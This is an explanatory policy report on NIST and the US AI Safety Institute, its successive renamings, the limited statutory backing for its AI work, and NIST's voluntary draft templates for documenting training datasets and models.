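# NIST and the US AI Safety Institute: Standards for Training Data and Safety Testing

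## What NIST and the institute are, and what counts as a standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement agency of the United States government. It is part of the Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI. It cannot license a model, fine its developer or order it off the market. NIST develops ways to measure things and publishes them for others to use. Since 2023 it has also housed a small centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, that tests advanced AI models by agreement with their developers. The centre has changed its name twice since then, so this report calls it "the institute" throughout.

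NIST and the institute both produce documents that people loosely call standards. Some concern training data (the text, images and other records from which a model learns), and others concern the finished model. Their authority varies, from a suggestion in a draft to a specification that a company can claim to meet.

### How NIST works

NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards, and most of that work doesn't involve AI. Its staff calibrate instruments, keep time and accredit testing laboratories. They also sell reference materials, which are samples, such as peanut butter, whose composition they have measured very precisely. A food laboratory can check its equipment by measuring the fat in NIST's peanut butter and comparing the result with NIST's figure. Few laboratories are legally required to do this, but they do it because their results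 are more useful when they agree with those of other laboratories.

The AI work takes much the same forms. NIST does its own research, and the recent projects it has announced include a model that finds safe ways out of a burning single-storey building. It also supplies reference data. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 the agency launched a service that grades models in selected areas on data it keeps exclusive. Exclusive data matter because a model trained on the questions can score well by recall alone.

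NIST also writes guidelines, which nobody is obliged to follow. In slides for its outside advisory committee, dated March 27, NIST (2026) listed three recent publications from the institute: one on automated evaluations, one on the statistics of evaluation and one on monitoring models after release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The publication on automated evaluations was still a draft, open to public comment until the end of March. NIST usually publishes a draft, lets anyone comment on it, and then publishes a revised version.

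Private organisations write most technical standards in the United States, and NIST employees take part in their committees alongside people from industry and universities. In a presentation on NIST's AI programmes to a summit of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private federation that coordinates these organisations, Schlenoff described the agency as a neutral convener of people who disagree about AI. NIST has recently tried to speed up the committees with "zero drafts", which are full preliminary texts. It writes each one after public comment on an outline and proposes it to a private standards body, which can change it or drop it.

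NIST divides its AI work roughly between the institute and the Information Technology Laboratory. The institute tests the most capable American and foreign models, writes guidelines for such tests and chairs a task force through which the defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies share their expertise on AI and national security. The laboratory, a much older and broader part of NIST, studies how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy and leads on technical standards. The laboratory therefore does most of NIST's work on describing datasets, while the institute produces the reports on particular models.

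### The institute's three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the autumn of 2023, alongside an executive order on AI, and filled its senior posts in the first months of 2024. The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 centred on safety, with the aims of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice and supporting cooperation among the bodies working on the problem. Its early work fits these aims. According to NIST's running list of the institute's news, it tested a model before release with its British counterpart and issued two drafts of a guideline on the misuse of powerful models. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of similar institutes.

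After President Trump took office in January 2025, the institute's future was unclear for some months. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name that kept the word "safety" and described a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. But on June 3, 2025, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without that word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

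The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and gave it six tasks. Three of them carried on what the institute had been doing. It was to write guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards; to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks to national security, with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the examples; and to coordinate with other federal agencies. The other three had a new slant:

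- to compare American systems with those of adversaries and follow the international competition;
- to look for security holes, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome" foreign regulation, and to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The word "safety" appears in none of the six, having been replaced by "security", and the range of risks narrowed. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which leaves less room for harms that researchers expect from future models but cannot yet show in a test.

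Observers disagreed from the first day about how much this changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in a comment for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. The later record partly supports both views. The institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, writing guidelines on evaluation and working with the British, so MacKenzie was right about the core mission. But nearly all the published assessments of single models in NIST's list from the following year cover Chinese systems, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and assessing such systems was the part of the mission that Lutnick added.

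On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. As a result, the institute received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Judging by its notices, the institute took its present name some time in the eight weeks between the order and November 24. Its notices from the summer of 2026 use CAISI. The first to use the longer name concerns how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. The next is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments dated November 24. (Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it.) NIST's main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence*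 (2017), was last revised on September 30, one day after the order. In a notice, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory explained that the agency was still "working to update its communications".

The renaming changed very little of substance. The current mission, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that Lutnick named the Information Technology Laboratory as the institute's partner in standards work, while the page has only "NIST staff". That edit may well predate the renaming.

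*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the order takes its definition of "superintelligence" from the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. This includes spam filters, so the new term does not limit the institute to machines cleverer than people, which is what the industry usually means by "superintelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley, 2026), from the law firm Wiley, adds that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone amends them, and sees a risk that federal language will drift away from that of international standards and state laws. This is at least a nuisance for an agency that hopes to get its drafts adopted by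 international committees, which still use "artificial intelligence".

### The consortium

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, which began in the institute's first months. Members join through a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory and outside partners work on a problem together. In March 2026 NIST said the consortium had more than 290 members.

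The group began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members on May 29, 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The National (2026) led its report with the loss of the word "safety", and FedScoop traced both the name and the wider scope to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That plan, a list of policy recommendations, asked for a consortium to develop measurement science and "promote the development of AI". NIST explained the change by saying that the group would now concentrate on innovation and adoption.

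The six task groups are less of a change than the name, since a safety consortium could have had the same ones. They cover testing, risks and impacts, the science of evaluation, the biases and limits of generative tools, documentation cards (short standard descriptions of a model or dataset), and chemical and biological security. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, which implies that little had happened for a while before then.

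### Four things that people call a standard

A baby's crib illustrates the different meanings of "standard". The gap between the slats must be too small for a child's body to slip through, and specifying its width requires a unit such as the inch, which is exactly 2.54 centimetres. The inch is a standard in NIST's oldest sense, **a unit or method of measurement**. It lets a maker in Ohio and a laboratory in Oregon agree on how wide the gap is, but it doesn't determine how wide the gap should be.

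Paediatricians and federal agencies also advise parents to put the baby down in a bare crib, without pillows or loose blankets. This advice is a **guideline**, because a parent who ignores it breaks no law, even if the evidence for it is excellent.

ASTM International is a private body whose committees include manufacturers, testing laboratories, consumer advocates and officials. Under open procedures, they agreed on a specification for cribs that limits the gap between slats to 2⅜ inches and includes a series of strength tests. This is **a voluntary consensus standard**. On its own, it binds only makers who adopt it or whose customers require it by contract. A maker's claim that a crib meets every requirement can be tested and found false, which isn't possible with advice to "consider" something.

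Since 2011, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has required every full-size crib sold in the United States to meet a standard based on ASTM's text. That standard is **a mandatory rule**, and a company that breaks it faces recalls and penalties. The wording about the slats hardly had to change when the standard became mandatory, but Congress and a regulator had to give it legal force because ASTM's private committee could not.

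These four kinds of standard are at very different stages in AI. There is no unit for how dangerous a model is, and much of NIST's research amounts to a search for measurement methods that different laboratories could repeat with the same result. There are many guidelines. The zero drafts are meant to start voluntary consensus standards, but they become standards only if a private body takes them through its own procedure. NIST issues no mandatory rules for AI.

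Politicians also mix up the meanings of "standard". "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said of the old institute in June 2025, and in the next sentence he promised that AI systems would stay secure to "our national security standards". Carvao found the language somewhat contradictory. It is also unclear which standards had limited anyone, since the institute had published only guidelines. Lutnick may have been thinking of the pressure guidelines can put on companies whose customers expect them to follow good advice, but companies are still free not to follow them.

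### Describing data, limiting data, testing models

Standards also differ in what they cover. AI standards can cover three different things, and success with one is poor evidence about the others.

Dataset documentation is a record of what a dataset is, where it came from and how its makers processed it. A content standard is a rule or recommendation about what the dataset may contain. For example, a table might hold ten thousand laboratory results on a bird flu virus, with each row giving a set of mutations and how readily the altered virus spread between ferrets. The documentation could accurately record the laboratories, dates, methods, units, licence, missing values and known errors, and a model trained on the table might still help somebody make the virus more contagious. Good documentation would make this easier, because it explains what the columns mean. Only a content standard could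 provide grounds for leaving the table out or restricting access to it. Harmless datasets are also commonly badly documented, such as a folder of unlabelled holiday photographs of mountains.

Safety testers give a finished model tasks and record what it does, and they need not have seen its training data. A bad result seldom identifies the records responsible, since a model can combine facts from a hundred harmless textbooks into something dangerous. Nor does a good result show that the data was acceptable, since a model trained on stolen medical files may pass every test for weapons knowledge.

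NIST has worked more on testing and documentation than on what training data may contain. By March 2026, it had published outlines for two zero drafts, one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models, but none on the contents of training data. None of the consortium's six task groups has that as its stated subject either.

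## What "statutory backing" means and how much of it exists

"Statutory backing" is support in an act of Congress, and it can take four forms. Suppose Congress wanted somebody to test chatbots for knowledge of chemical weapons:

- It could order NIST to develop the tests, which would give the agency a duty to do the work.
- It could found an office for the purpose and fund it for years ahead, which would give the testers a secure existence and budget.
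- It could let the office's staff require a company to hand over a model, which would be a power to demand access.
- It could forbid companies to sell a model that fails, which would give the result legal force.

Any of these can exist without the others. The crib specification, for example, has legal force, although Congress gave ASTM International no duty to write it and no power to enter a factory. By contrast, Congress has given NIST many AI tasks, but the results don't bind anyone.

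| Sense of statutory backing | NIST's AI work | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to do the work | Yes, since 2021 | None of its own; it does work that Congress ordered or allowed NIST to do |
| Secure existence and budget | NIST has a founding act from 1901, but its AI funding has an authorisation only up to fiscal year 2025 | No founding act; the Commerce Department set it up |
| Power to demand access to models | No | No; it relies on agreements with developers |
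| Legal force for the result | No | No |

The House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes a bill that would establish the institute in statute, but so far the bill has passed only in committee.

### What Congress ordered

Most of NIST's legal duties on AI are in one section of the U.S. Code, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1. Congress enacted it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. In this section, "the Institute" means NIST itself. The AI testing centre was created almost three years after the Act became law, so neither the original section nor its 2022 amendment mentions it.

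Subsection (a) requires NIST to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and to support a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems, technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and standards and guidelines for testing training data and applications for bias. Only the last of these four duties concerns what is inside a dataset. Congress asked for ways to test for bias but set no limit on how much bias a dataset may have.

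Subsection (b) lists things that NIST's director "may" do, so it permits them but doesn't require them. The director may support research and voluntary standards on topics such as privacy, computer chips, resistance to attack, auditing and the documentation of models. NIST may also sign contracts and research agreements and produce datasets for others to use. One permitted topic is how to "clean, label, and standardize data", where "clean" means to make usable. Cleaning data in this sense, for example by making units consistent and deleting duplicate rows, doesn't remove dangerous content such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

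The list of topics ends with any other area that the director considers critical to trustworthy AI. NIST could therefore write guidelines on harmful material in training data without new legislation, though Congress hasn't told it to. The institute's work also seems to fit under these permissions, since they cover safety, benchmarks and agreements with outside organisations. But they give the institute little protection, because they don't require the director to keep supporting its work.

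Subsection (d) requires NIST to take part in developing AI standards, and (e) required it to write guidance within a year on voluntary data sharing between industry, federally funded research centres and agencies. Subsection (g), which Congress added in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, concerns testbeds, controlled settings in which researchers can find out how AI systems malfunction or give way to attack. NIST's web page *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* describes the 2022 act as directing it to establish testbeds, but the Code provides only that the director "may" establish them.

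Subsection (h) authorised $64 million for fiscal year 2021 and about 10% more each year after that, reaching $93.7 million for 2025. It lists no sum for any later year. An authorisation doesn't itself provide money. Congress does that in annual spending acts, which can give less than the authorised sum and can keep funding a programme after its authorisation has run out.

NIST's duties continued after the list of sums ended. In the 2022 act, Congress told NIST's director to continue carrying out the activities of the 2020 act, according to the U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence* section. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still listed the four-part mission among the requirements in force that September.

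All of these orders are addressed to NIST. None of the eight subsections requires a developer to document a dataset, submit a model or follow a guideline. The section mentions companies mainly as collaborators, and Congress called the risk framework, the data-sharing arrangements and the standards "voluntary".

### Two duties with deadlines

Subsections (c) and (f) show how weak a duty of this kind can be in practice. Both require the director to produce something by a fixed date, but neither sets a penalty for lateness.

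Subsection (c) gave NIST two years, until January 1, 2023, to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that month, after gathering views through a request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

The framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital, for example, might want to use a model to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital governs by deciding who answers for its AI systems and who can switch one off. It maps by writing down what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, such as staff using it on children when its makers trained it on adults. It measures by checking how many cases the model misses, and whether it misses more in some groups of patients.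 It manages by acting on what it has found, perhaps by keeping the model off the children's ward and having a nurse check its low-risk predictions. Governing covers everything the hospital does with AI, while the hospital can apply the other three functions to one system at a time.

The framework has no pass mark, so a hospital could work through all four functions and still accept a model that misses a fifth of cases, if it had decided that was tolerable. NIST therefore met its duty by providing a method for thinking about risk, and left each organisation to decide how much to accept.

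Subsection (f) gave NIST one year, until January 1, 2022, to develop best practices for datasets used to train AI systems. These were to include standards for metadata on where the data came from, why it was collected, what uses are authorised, and which populations it includes or leaves out. NIST was also to develop standards for the privacy and security of "datasets with human characteristics".

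*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full public draft on the subject, came out in July 2026, four and a half years after the deadline. Its foreword attributes the draft to a pilot project that NIST announced in March 2025 and to industry's interest in cheaper documentation. NIST chose the pilot's topics after asking the public. The foreword doesn't mention the duty in subsection (f).

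There is little sign that NIST regards any earlier publication as having met that duty. Its web page on its mandates, updated on March 27, 2026, includes the risk framework and the tests for bias. The page omits dataset documentation and data-sharing guidance, and doesn't name a document that fulfils either duty.

GAO also left dataset documentation out of its list of current requirements. This is weaker evidence, because GAO listed only government-wide requirements with work remaining, and it may have considered this one too narrow or already finished. The Commerce Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) offers guidelines on a related subject, but it isn't NIST's response to subsection (f) either. It came from a departmental board that exists to carry out a different act, on evidence-based policymaking.

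Some members of Congress seem to think this work still needs to be done. The *AI Development Practices Act*, a 2024 bill from House Science Committee Democrats, would have had NIST catalogue good practice on several subjects, possibly including how developers record a training dataset's sources, filters and personal information. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35–0 for a bill directing NIST to pilot voluntary templates for documenting models.

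It isn't clear why the framework arrived within a month of its deadline and the dataset documentation guidance more than four years late. The framework had more support, since NIST also traces it to the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and to an earlier federal plan on standards. Dataset documentation had only a short subsection of the statute and a deadline. When a statutory duty carries no penalty, meeting it depends on someone in Congress or the agency continuing to ask about it.

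### Work that rests on an executive order

President Biden got faster results with an executive order, but they were easier to undo. Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists nine assignments for NIST, and most of them had a deadline of 270 days. They included:

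- companions to the risk framework and to NIST's framework for secure software, adapted to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content;
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what models can do, with a focus on abilities that could cause harm;
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- a report on labelling and detecting synthetic content, and on preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material;
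- a plan for work on AI standards with other countries.

In May 2024, NIST asked for comments on several drafts in the Federal Register notice *Request for Comments on Draft Documents Responsive to NIST's Assignments* (2024). On July 26, 2024, the order's 270-day deadline, it released final reports on generative AI, secure software and international standards, along with the institute's first draft on the misuse of powerful models. The final report on synthetic content followed in November, almost three years after the statutory deadline for dataset documentation.

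The order also led to a way to demand information from companies, which section 278h-1 does not provide. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial production, to require developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results. This legal power came from that act, did not belong to NIST, and depended on a president who wanted to use it for this purpose.

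President Trump revoked Order 14110 with *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110.

Revocation ended NIST's instructions but did not remove what the agency had already published. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), for example, is still in the agency's online library. Voluntary guidelines lose little legal status when the order behind them is revoked. Unfinished work is at greater risk because the agency no longer has an order to complete it. A June 2026 order concerning the institute's access to models could be revoked in the same way.

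The risk framework was safer because Congress had required it. The institute also survived when the executive order was revoked, because founding it was not among the nine assignments that NIST lists under the order. The Commerce Department had set up the institute by its own decision, and could later rename it and change its tasks the same way.

### The Action Plan and the unfinished revision

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a list of recommendations, so it has even less legal weight than an executive order, but NIST treats it much like a work order. In its March 2026 slides, NIST counted more than 25 actions, out of over 90, that name the agency, and matched most of its projects to an item in the plan. The plan recommends that NIST help write security standards for AI data centres, publish guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate their own AI systems, and consider turning an evaluation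 of deepfake detection into a formal guideline. It also recommends research on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

Work on these items has continued into autumn 2026. In November the agency announced NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on how organisations should respond when an AI system is attacked, malfunctions or behaves in unintended ways. More than 400 people had attended the workshop in May, and NIST cited the Action Plan as the reason for the work.

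In Section 278h-1, Congress allowed NIST to work on almost any aspect of trustworthy AI and required rather little, so each administration can set its own priorities for the programme. The Biden administration chose synthetic content and misuse, and the Trump administration has added Chinese models and data centres, all of which the section permits.

One of the plan's instructions is for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the risk framework. More than a year later, the revision appears to be unfinished. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its plans, and in August a notice on the NIST page for version 1.0 still described the new version as "in progress". NIST's overview page, last revised on September 30, 2026, still listed the framework under its old name, along with a proposal to adapt it for critical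 infrastructure.

It is unclear how much the revision will change the framework. The framework's executive summary doesn't use any of the three listed terms, but it mentions the planet, sustainability and fairness. NIST could delete only the listed terms, or also remove ideas that people might associate with them.

Subsection (c) of the statute requires the framework to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias. Even under a new president, NIST can't drop those subjects altogether unless Congress amends the law, though it can change how it describes them. Misinformation and climate change aren't on the statutory list, so NIST is free to remove them.

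### The preference for private standards

An older law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, affects what becomes of NIST's drafts. The act, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of their own. An agency may make an exception when using such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. For instance, if the Coast Guard needs a specification for life jackets, it should first look for a suitable one from a body such as ASTM.

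OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, explains how agencies should apply this preference and what makes a private group a consensus body. The group must be open to interested parties and balanced among them, follow due process, hear appeals and reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous. A specification that three large AI companies agreed on in private would not qualify as a consensus standard. The circular also encourages agency staff to join standards committees, and NIST coordinates this work across the government.

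Congress repeated the preference in the 2020 act. Subsection (b) allows NIST to support voluntary consensus standards for AI, and subsection (c) requires the risk framework to incorporate them. NIST may still write guidelines, but if it wants a federal agency to use an AI standard, the 1995 act gives it a good reason to take the text to a private committee first.

The committees can be slow. NIST reports that people it consulted wanted AI standards quickly but also wanted a wider range of people to help write them, which makes speed harder to achieve. NIST is trying to do both through its zero drafts.

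In this process, NIST gives up control over the result. The dataset documentation draft is to go to the American committee that feeds into the international committee on AI. Either committee could decline it, and Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" in both. Their draft uses "shall" for some items, but only to mark what an organisation must do before it can truthfully claim conformity, which means meeting every requirement.

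The 1995 act doesn't oblige companies to adopt the finished standard either, because it instructs federal agencies. But if an agency later needed an AI documentation standard for a contract or regulation, the act would steer it towards the committee's final version, even if the committee had removed the parts that NIST thought most important.

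## Standards for describing a dataset

NIST's most detailed text on describing training data is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1), a draft it published in July 2026. It covers many of the topics on which Congress had asked for best practices by 2022. The draft centres on two forms for companies to fill in, one about a dataset and one about a model. The forms are voluntary and set no limit on what a dataset may contain, so their value depends on how much a company must disclose to truthfully claim that it follows them. At the lowest level of conformity, a company has to disclose little more than the dataset's name.

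### From datasheets to the NIST draft

Electronic components, even simple ones, come with datasheets that give their operating limits and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for machine learning datasets, which people often shared without any such record. A dataset's creators would answer questions on seven subjects: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned or labelled it, what it is good for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. One question is whether viewing the data directly might offend or distress someone. Gebru and colleagues advised against automating the answers because they wanted the questions to make creators think about their choices as they worked.

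Many other groups then wrote their own forms. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, analysed 37 proposed frameworks and 21 studies of their use, and noted that researchers still knew rather little about how documentation improves AI governance. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), the first version of the present draft, cites the inconsistency among these forms as a reason for a standard. If one company measures its dataset in gigabytes and another in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a buyer can't easily tell which dataset is larger. The 2026 draft wouldn't solve this problem, since it accepts either unit.

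The pilot of NIST's Zero Drafts project covers two topics, documentation and testing. NIST deferred a map of AI terminology and a text on technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. NIST released the documentation outline in September 2025. The comment period for the full draft closed on September 16, 2026, and NIST has said the next revision may be the final one.

The draft differs from the outline mainly in how firmly NIST words its advice. The outline recommended that companies provide all six of its dataset fields but required none, and NIST asked commenters which ones it should require. The draft requires one of its seven fields, recommends two and leaves four optional, so it is weaker than the outline at this level. It is firmer about the smaller parts of each field, which the outline's appendix listed only as an example. The draft turns that breakdown into a "default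 profile" with its own requirements.

### Seven fields and three labels

The draft applies to any organisation and any type of AI model. It concerns documents for the public, but the dataset itself may stay private, so a company can use the template to describe data that it will never release. The seven fields are:

- identifying descriptors, such as a name and version number (required);
- intended use (optional);
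- usage rights and restrictions, such as a licence (optional);
- composition and provenance, meaning what the dataset contains, where the data came from and how the provider processed them (recommended);
- evaluation, meaning evidence of the data's quality, fitness for use and risks (optional);
- maintenance and monitoring after release (optional);
- governance, meaning the policies and practices that the provider followed (recommended).

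The three labels correspond to verbs in international standards, where "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Only a missing required field prevents a company from claiming conformity. Amironesei and Dunietz state that a company can still make the claim if it leaves out a recommended field.

"Shall" also governs where information goes. If a company chooses to publish something that matches one of the fields, the company has to put it in that field or refer to it there, and can't fill the field with unrelated material. For example, a ban on using a dataset for face recognition belongs under usage rights and can't appear only in a paragraph about the dataset's history. This helps readers and their software compare many datasets quickly.

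A profile adapts the base template to a particular domain, technology, country or level of risk. It can add fields, divide existing ones into subfields and attach conditions, such as requiring a privacy policy only for medical data. It can raise a field's label from optional to required, but can't lower the template's labels.

Anyone may write a profile. A hospital network's profile could demand a full account of patient consent, while a trade association's could require barely more than the base template. A claim of conformity has to name either the base template or a specific profile, and a reader has to look up the profile to learn what it requires.

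### One dataset described twice

Suppose a company called Marlow crawled 60 million posts from 9,000 local discussion forums and sells the collection, TownTalk, under licence to companies that train chatbots. The posts date from 2015 to 2025 and are about lost dogs, planning disputes, unreliable plumbers and the writers' illnesses. Marlow deleted duplicates and any post containing any of 400 pornographic words. Its staff have noticed phone numbers in the posts but have never counted them.

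To meet the minimum requirement, Marlow could publish a single line: "TownTalk, version 2, released by Marlow on March 3, 2026." This identifies the dataset, which is all the required field has to do. A reader wouldn't learn that TownTalk consists of text or that the text came from forums where people discussed their illnesses.

The default profile requires considerably more, though many of its requirements apply only under certain conditions.

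| Fact about TownTalk | Bare conformity | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Which dataset this is | Required | Required |
| Short description | May omit | Required |
| Licence and prohibited uses | May omit | Required, because outsiders can get the data under a licence |
| Period that the posts describe | May omit | Required, but may be approximate |
| Phone numbers and other personal information | May omit | Required, because Marlow knows of them |
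| Checks that the data suit chatbot training | May omit | Required, because Marlow sells the data for a defined task |
| Analysis of risks | May omit | Required if somebody has publicly documented harm and traced it to TownTalk or similar datasets |
| Which forums the posts came from | May omit | May omit (recommended) |
| Deletion of posts with pornographic words | May omit | May omit (recommended) |
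| Number of posts | May omit | May omit (optional) |

The default profile makes composition and provenance a required field, but this only means that the field has to contain something, because its subfields keep their own labels. Marlow could leave out the forums, since its entries on the period and the personal information would already fill the field. Its short description might read "informal English text, suitable for training chatbots".

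Marlow would have to disclose even less if it kept TownTalk to itself and trained its own chatbot on it. The requirements to give a version number, a release date and a licence apply only when people outside the company can get the data. The developers of the best-known chatbots seldom release their training data.

The model template has a larger gap. Most people will come across a chatbot rather than the datasets behind it, so they would look for its model documentation. The default profile for models recommends describing the training data but doesn't require it. A developer that does describe a dataset there is supposed to use the dataset profile, but it may relax that profile's requirements for information it doesn't have or can't reveal. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that its documentation conforms to NIST's default model profile even if the documentation omits the training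 data entirely.

### Data that nobody checked

Marlow has to report the phone numbers because the default profile requires an entry on personal information when a dataset is "known" to contain it. A rival that crawled the same 9,000 forums without reading any posts would have nothing to report, although its dataset would contain the same phone numbers. NIST's outline suggested, though only in an appendix, that providers describe whether the dataset included personal or confidential information. A provider that followed this suggestion would have had to find out or admit that it didn't know.

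There is a reasonable case for "known". Nobody can read 60 million posts, and software that searches for names and phone numbers misses some of them, so a provider that wrote "none" could easily be wrong. But the draft doesn't define the word, so it is unclear whether a company "knows" about a phone number that one engineer saw and never mentioned, or about names that anyone would expect on a discussion forum.

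The rule also gives a company a reason not to search, since a search can only add to what it has to report. NIST could keep the word and remove this incentive by requiring every provider to describe how it looked for personal information or state that it didn't. One requirement already in the profile applies whether or not the provider searches. A provider has to analyse a dataset's risks if anyone has publicly documented harm from that dataset or a similar one, though the draft also leaves "similar" undefined.

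The profile recommends that a provider describe how it processed the source data, including any "filtering of undesired or prohibited content", but the entry is optional if the provider did no processing. A missing entry could therefore mean that the provider filtered nothing, or that it filtered the data carefully and didn't say so. The draft avoids this ambiguity for annotation, the work of adding labels to data, by recommending an entry in every case and letting the provider state that there was no annotation.

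A completed entry on processing may still omit harmful content, because the entry also covers routine work such as formatting and filling in missing values. Marlow could write that it deleted duplicates without mentioning its list of 400 words, a crude filter that would delete some medical questions and miss any obscenity with an unusual spelling. *Datasheets for Datasets* asks directly whether a dataset contains offensive or disturbing material, but the profile has no equivalent entry.

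The draft also doesn't cover whole AI systems. A chatbot is usually a model combined with other software, such as a filter that checks the model's answers before users see them. Suppose a model trained on TownTalk repeats phone numbers, and its developer adds a filter to block them. The dataset and model documents might describe the risk accurately, but neither template covers the filter, even though users' privacy now depends on it.

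The definition of a dataset has a similar effect, since it covers only data intended for training or evaluating AI. Some chatbots look up facts in a collection of documents while they answer. If a chatbot used TownTalk only in this way, the definition would not cover TownTalk, although the chatbot could still quote a stranger's post about an illness.

Amironesei and Dunietz say they excluded systems because they consider the research on them less mature than the research on datasets and models. They also found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and leave out others, and invited reviewers to suggest one. These are fair reasons for starting with datasets and models, but the exclusion means that a complete set of conforming documents could still miss an important safeguard or source of data.

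### What to hold back

The draft describes a conflict between "informativeness" and "judiciousness", so more disclosure isn't always better. A document is informative if it gives its audience what they need to understand and use the dataset. It is judicious if it contains only what is relevant and fit for the public, which excludes private and proprietary information. The draft gives the example of a person who wants to assess a model that processes personal information. Details of the training data would help, but they might expose the people whose information it contains.

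TownTalk's list of forums would show a buyer whether the posts come mostly from wealthy suburbs, and would let members find out that a company was selling their words. But if the list included a small forum for people with HIV, it could lead a stranger to their posts. An attacker who knew that Marlow crawled the same forums every year could also fill one with false information, hoping a future chatbot would learn it. Marlow might sensibly publish most of the list and describe the most sensitive forums only by type.

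But Marlow may have other reasons for keeping the list private. A competitor could copy it, and forum owners could use it to sue for copyright infringement. The draft advises each organisation to make these trade-offs according to its own context and objectives. The templates don't require organisations to mark or explain omissions, so a reader can't tell whether an omission protects patients or Marlow. A short note such as "we withheld 40 health forums to protect their members" would reveal little and make the omission much easier to judge.

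### What commenters asked for

Business groups mostly wanted the draft to require less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, supported a voluntary standard but asked for less prescriptive language. It argued that detailed records of training data could breach licences and other contracts and expose companies to lawsuits, and it preferred openness about models to openness about datasets. It also asked NIST to remove the types of algorithm developers used, model size and training settings from the templates. The software industry group BSA (2025) asked for different tiers of documentation and better protection for proprietary information.

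The 2026 draft gives these groups much of what they wanted. It keeps all three items that the Chamber had singled out but requires none of them. The labels and profiles create something like tiers. NIST also clarified how dataset records fit into model records, which the Chamber had found confusing, by providing a separate entry for each dataset a developer used.

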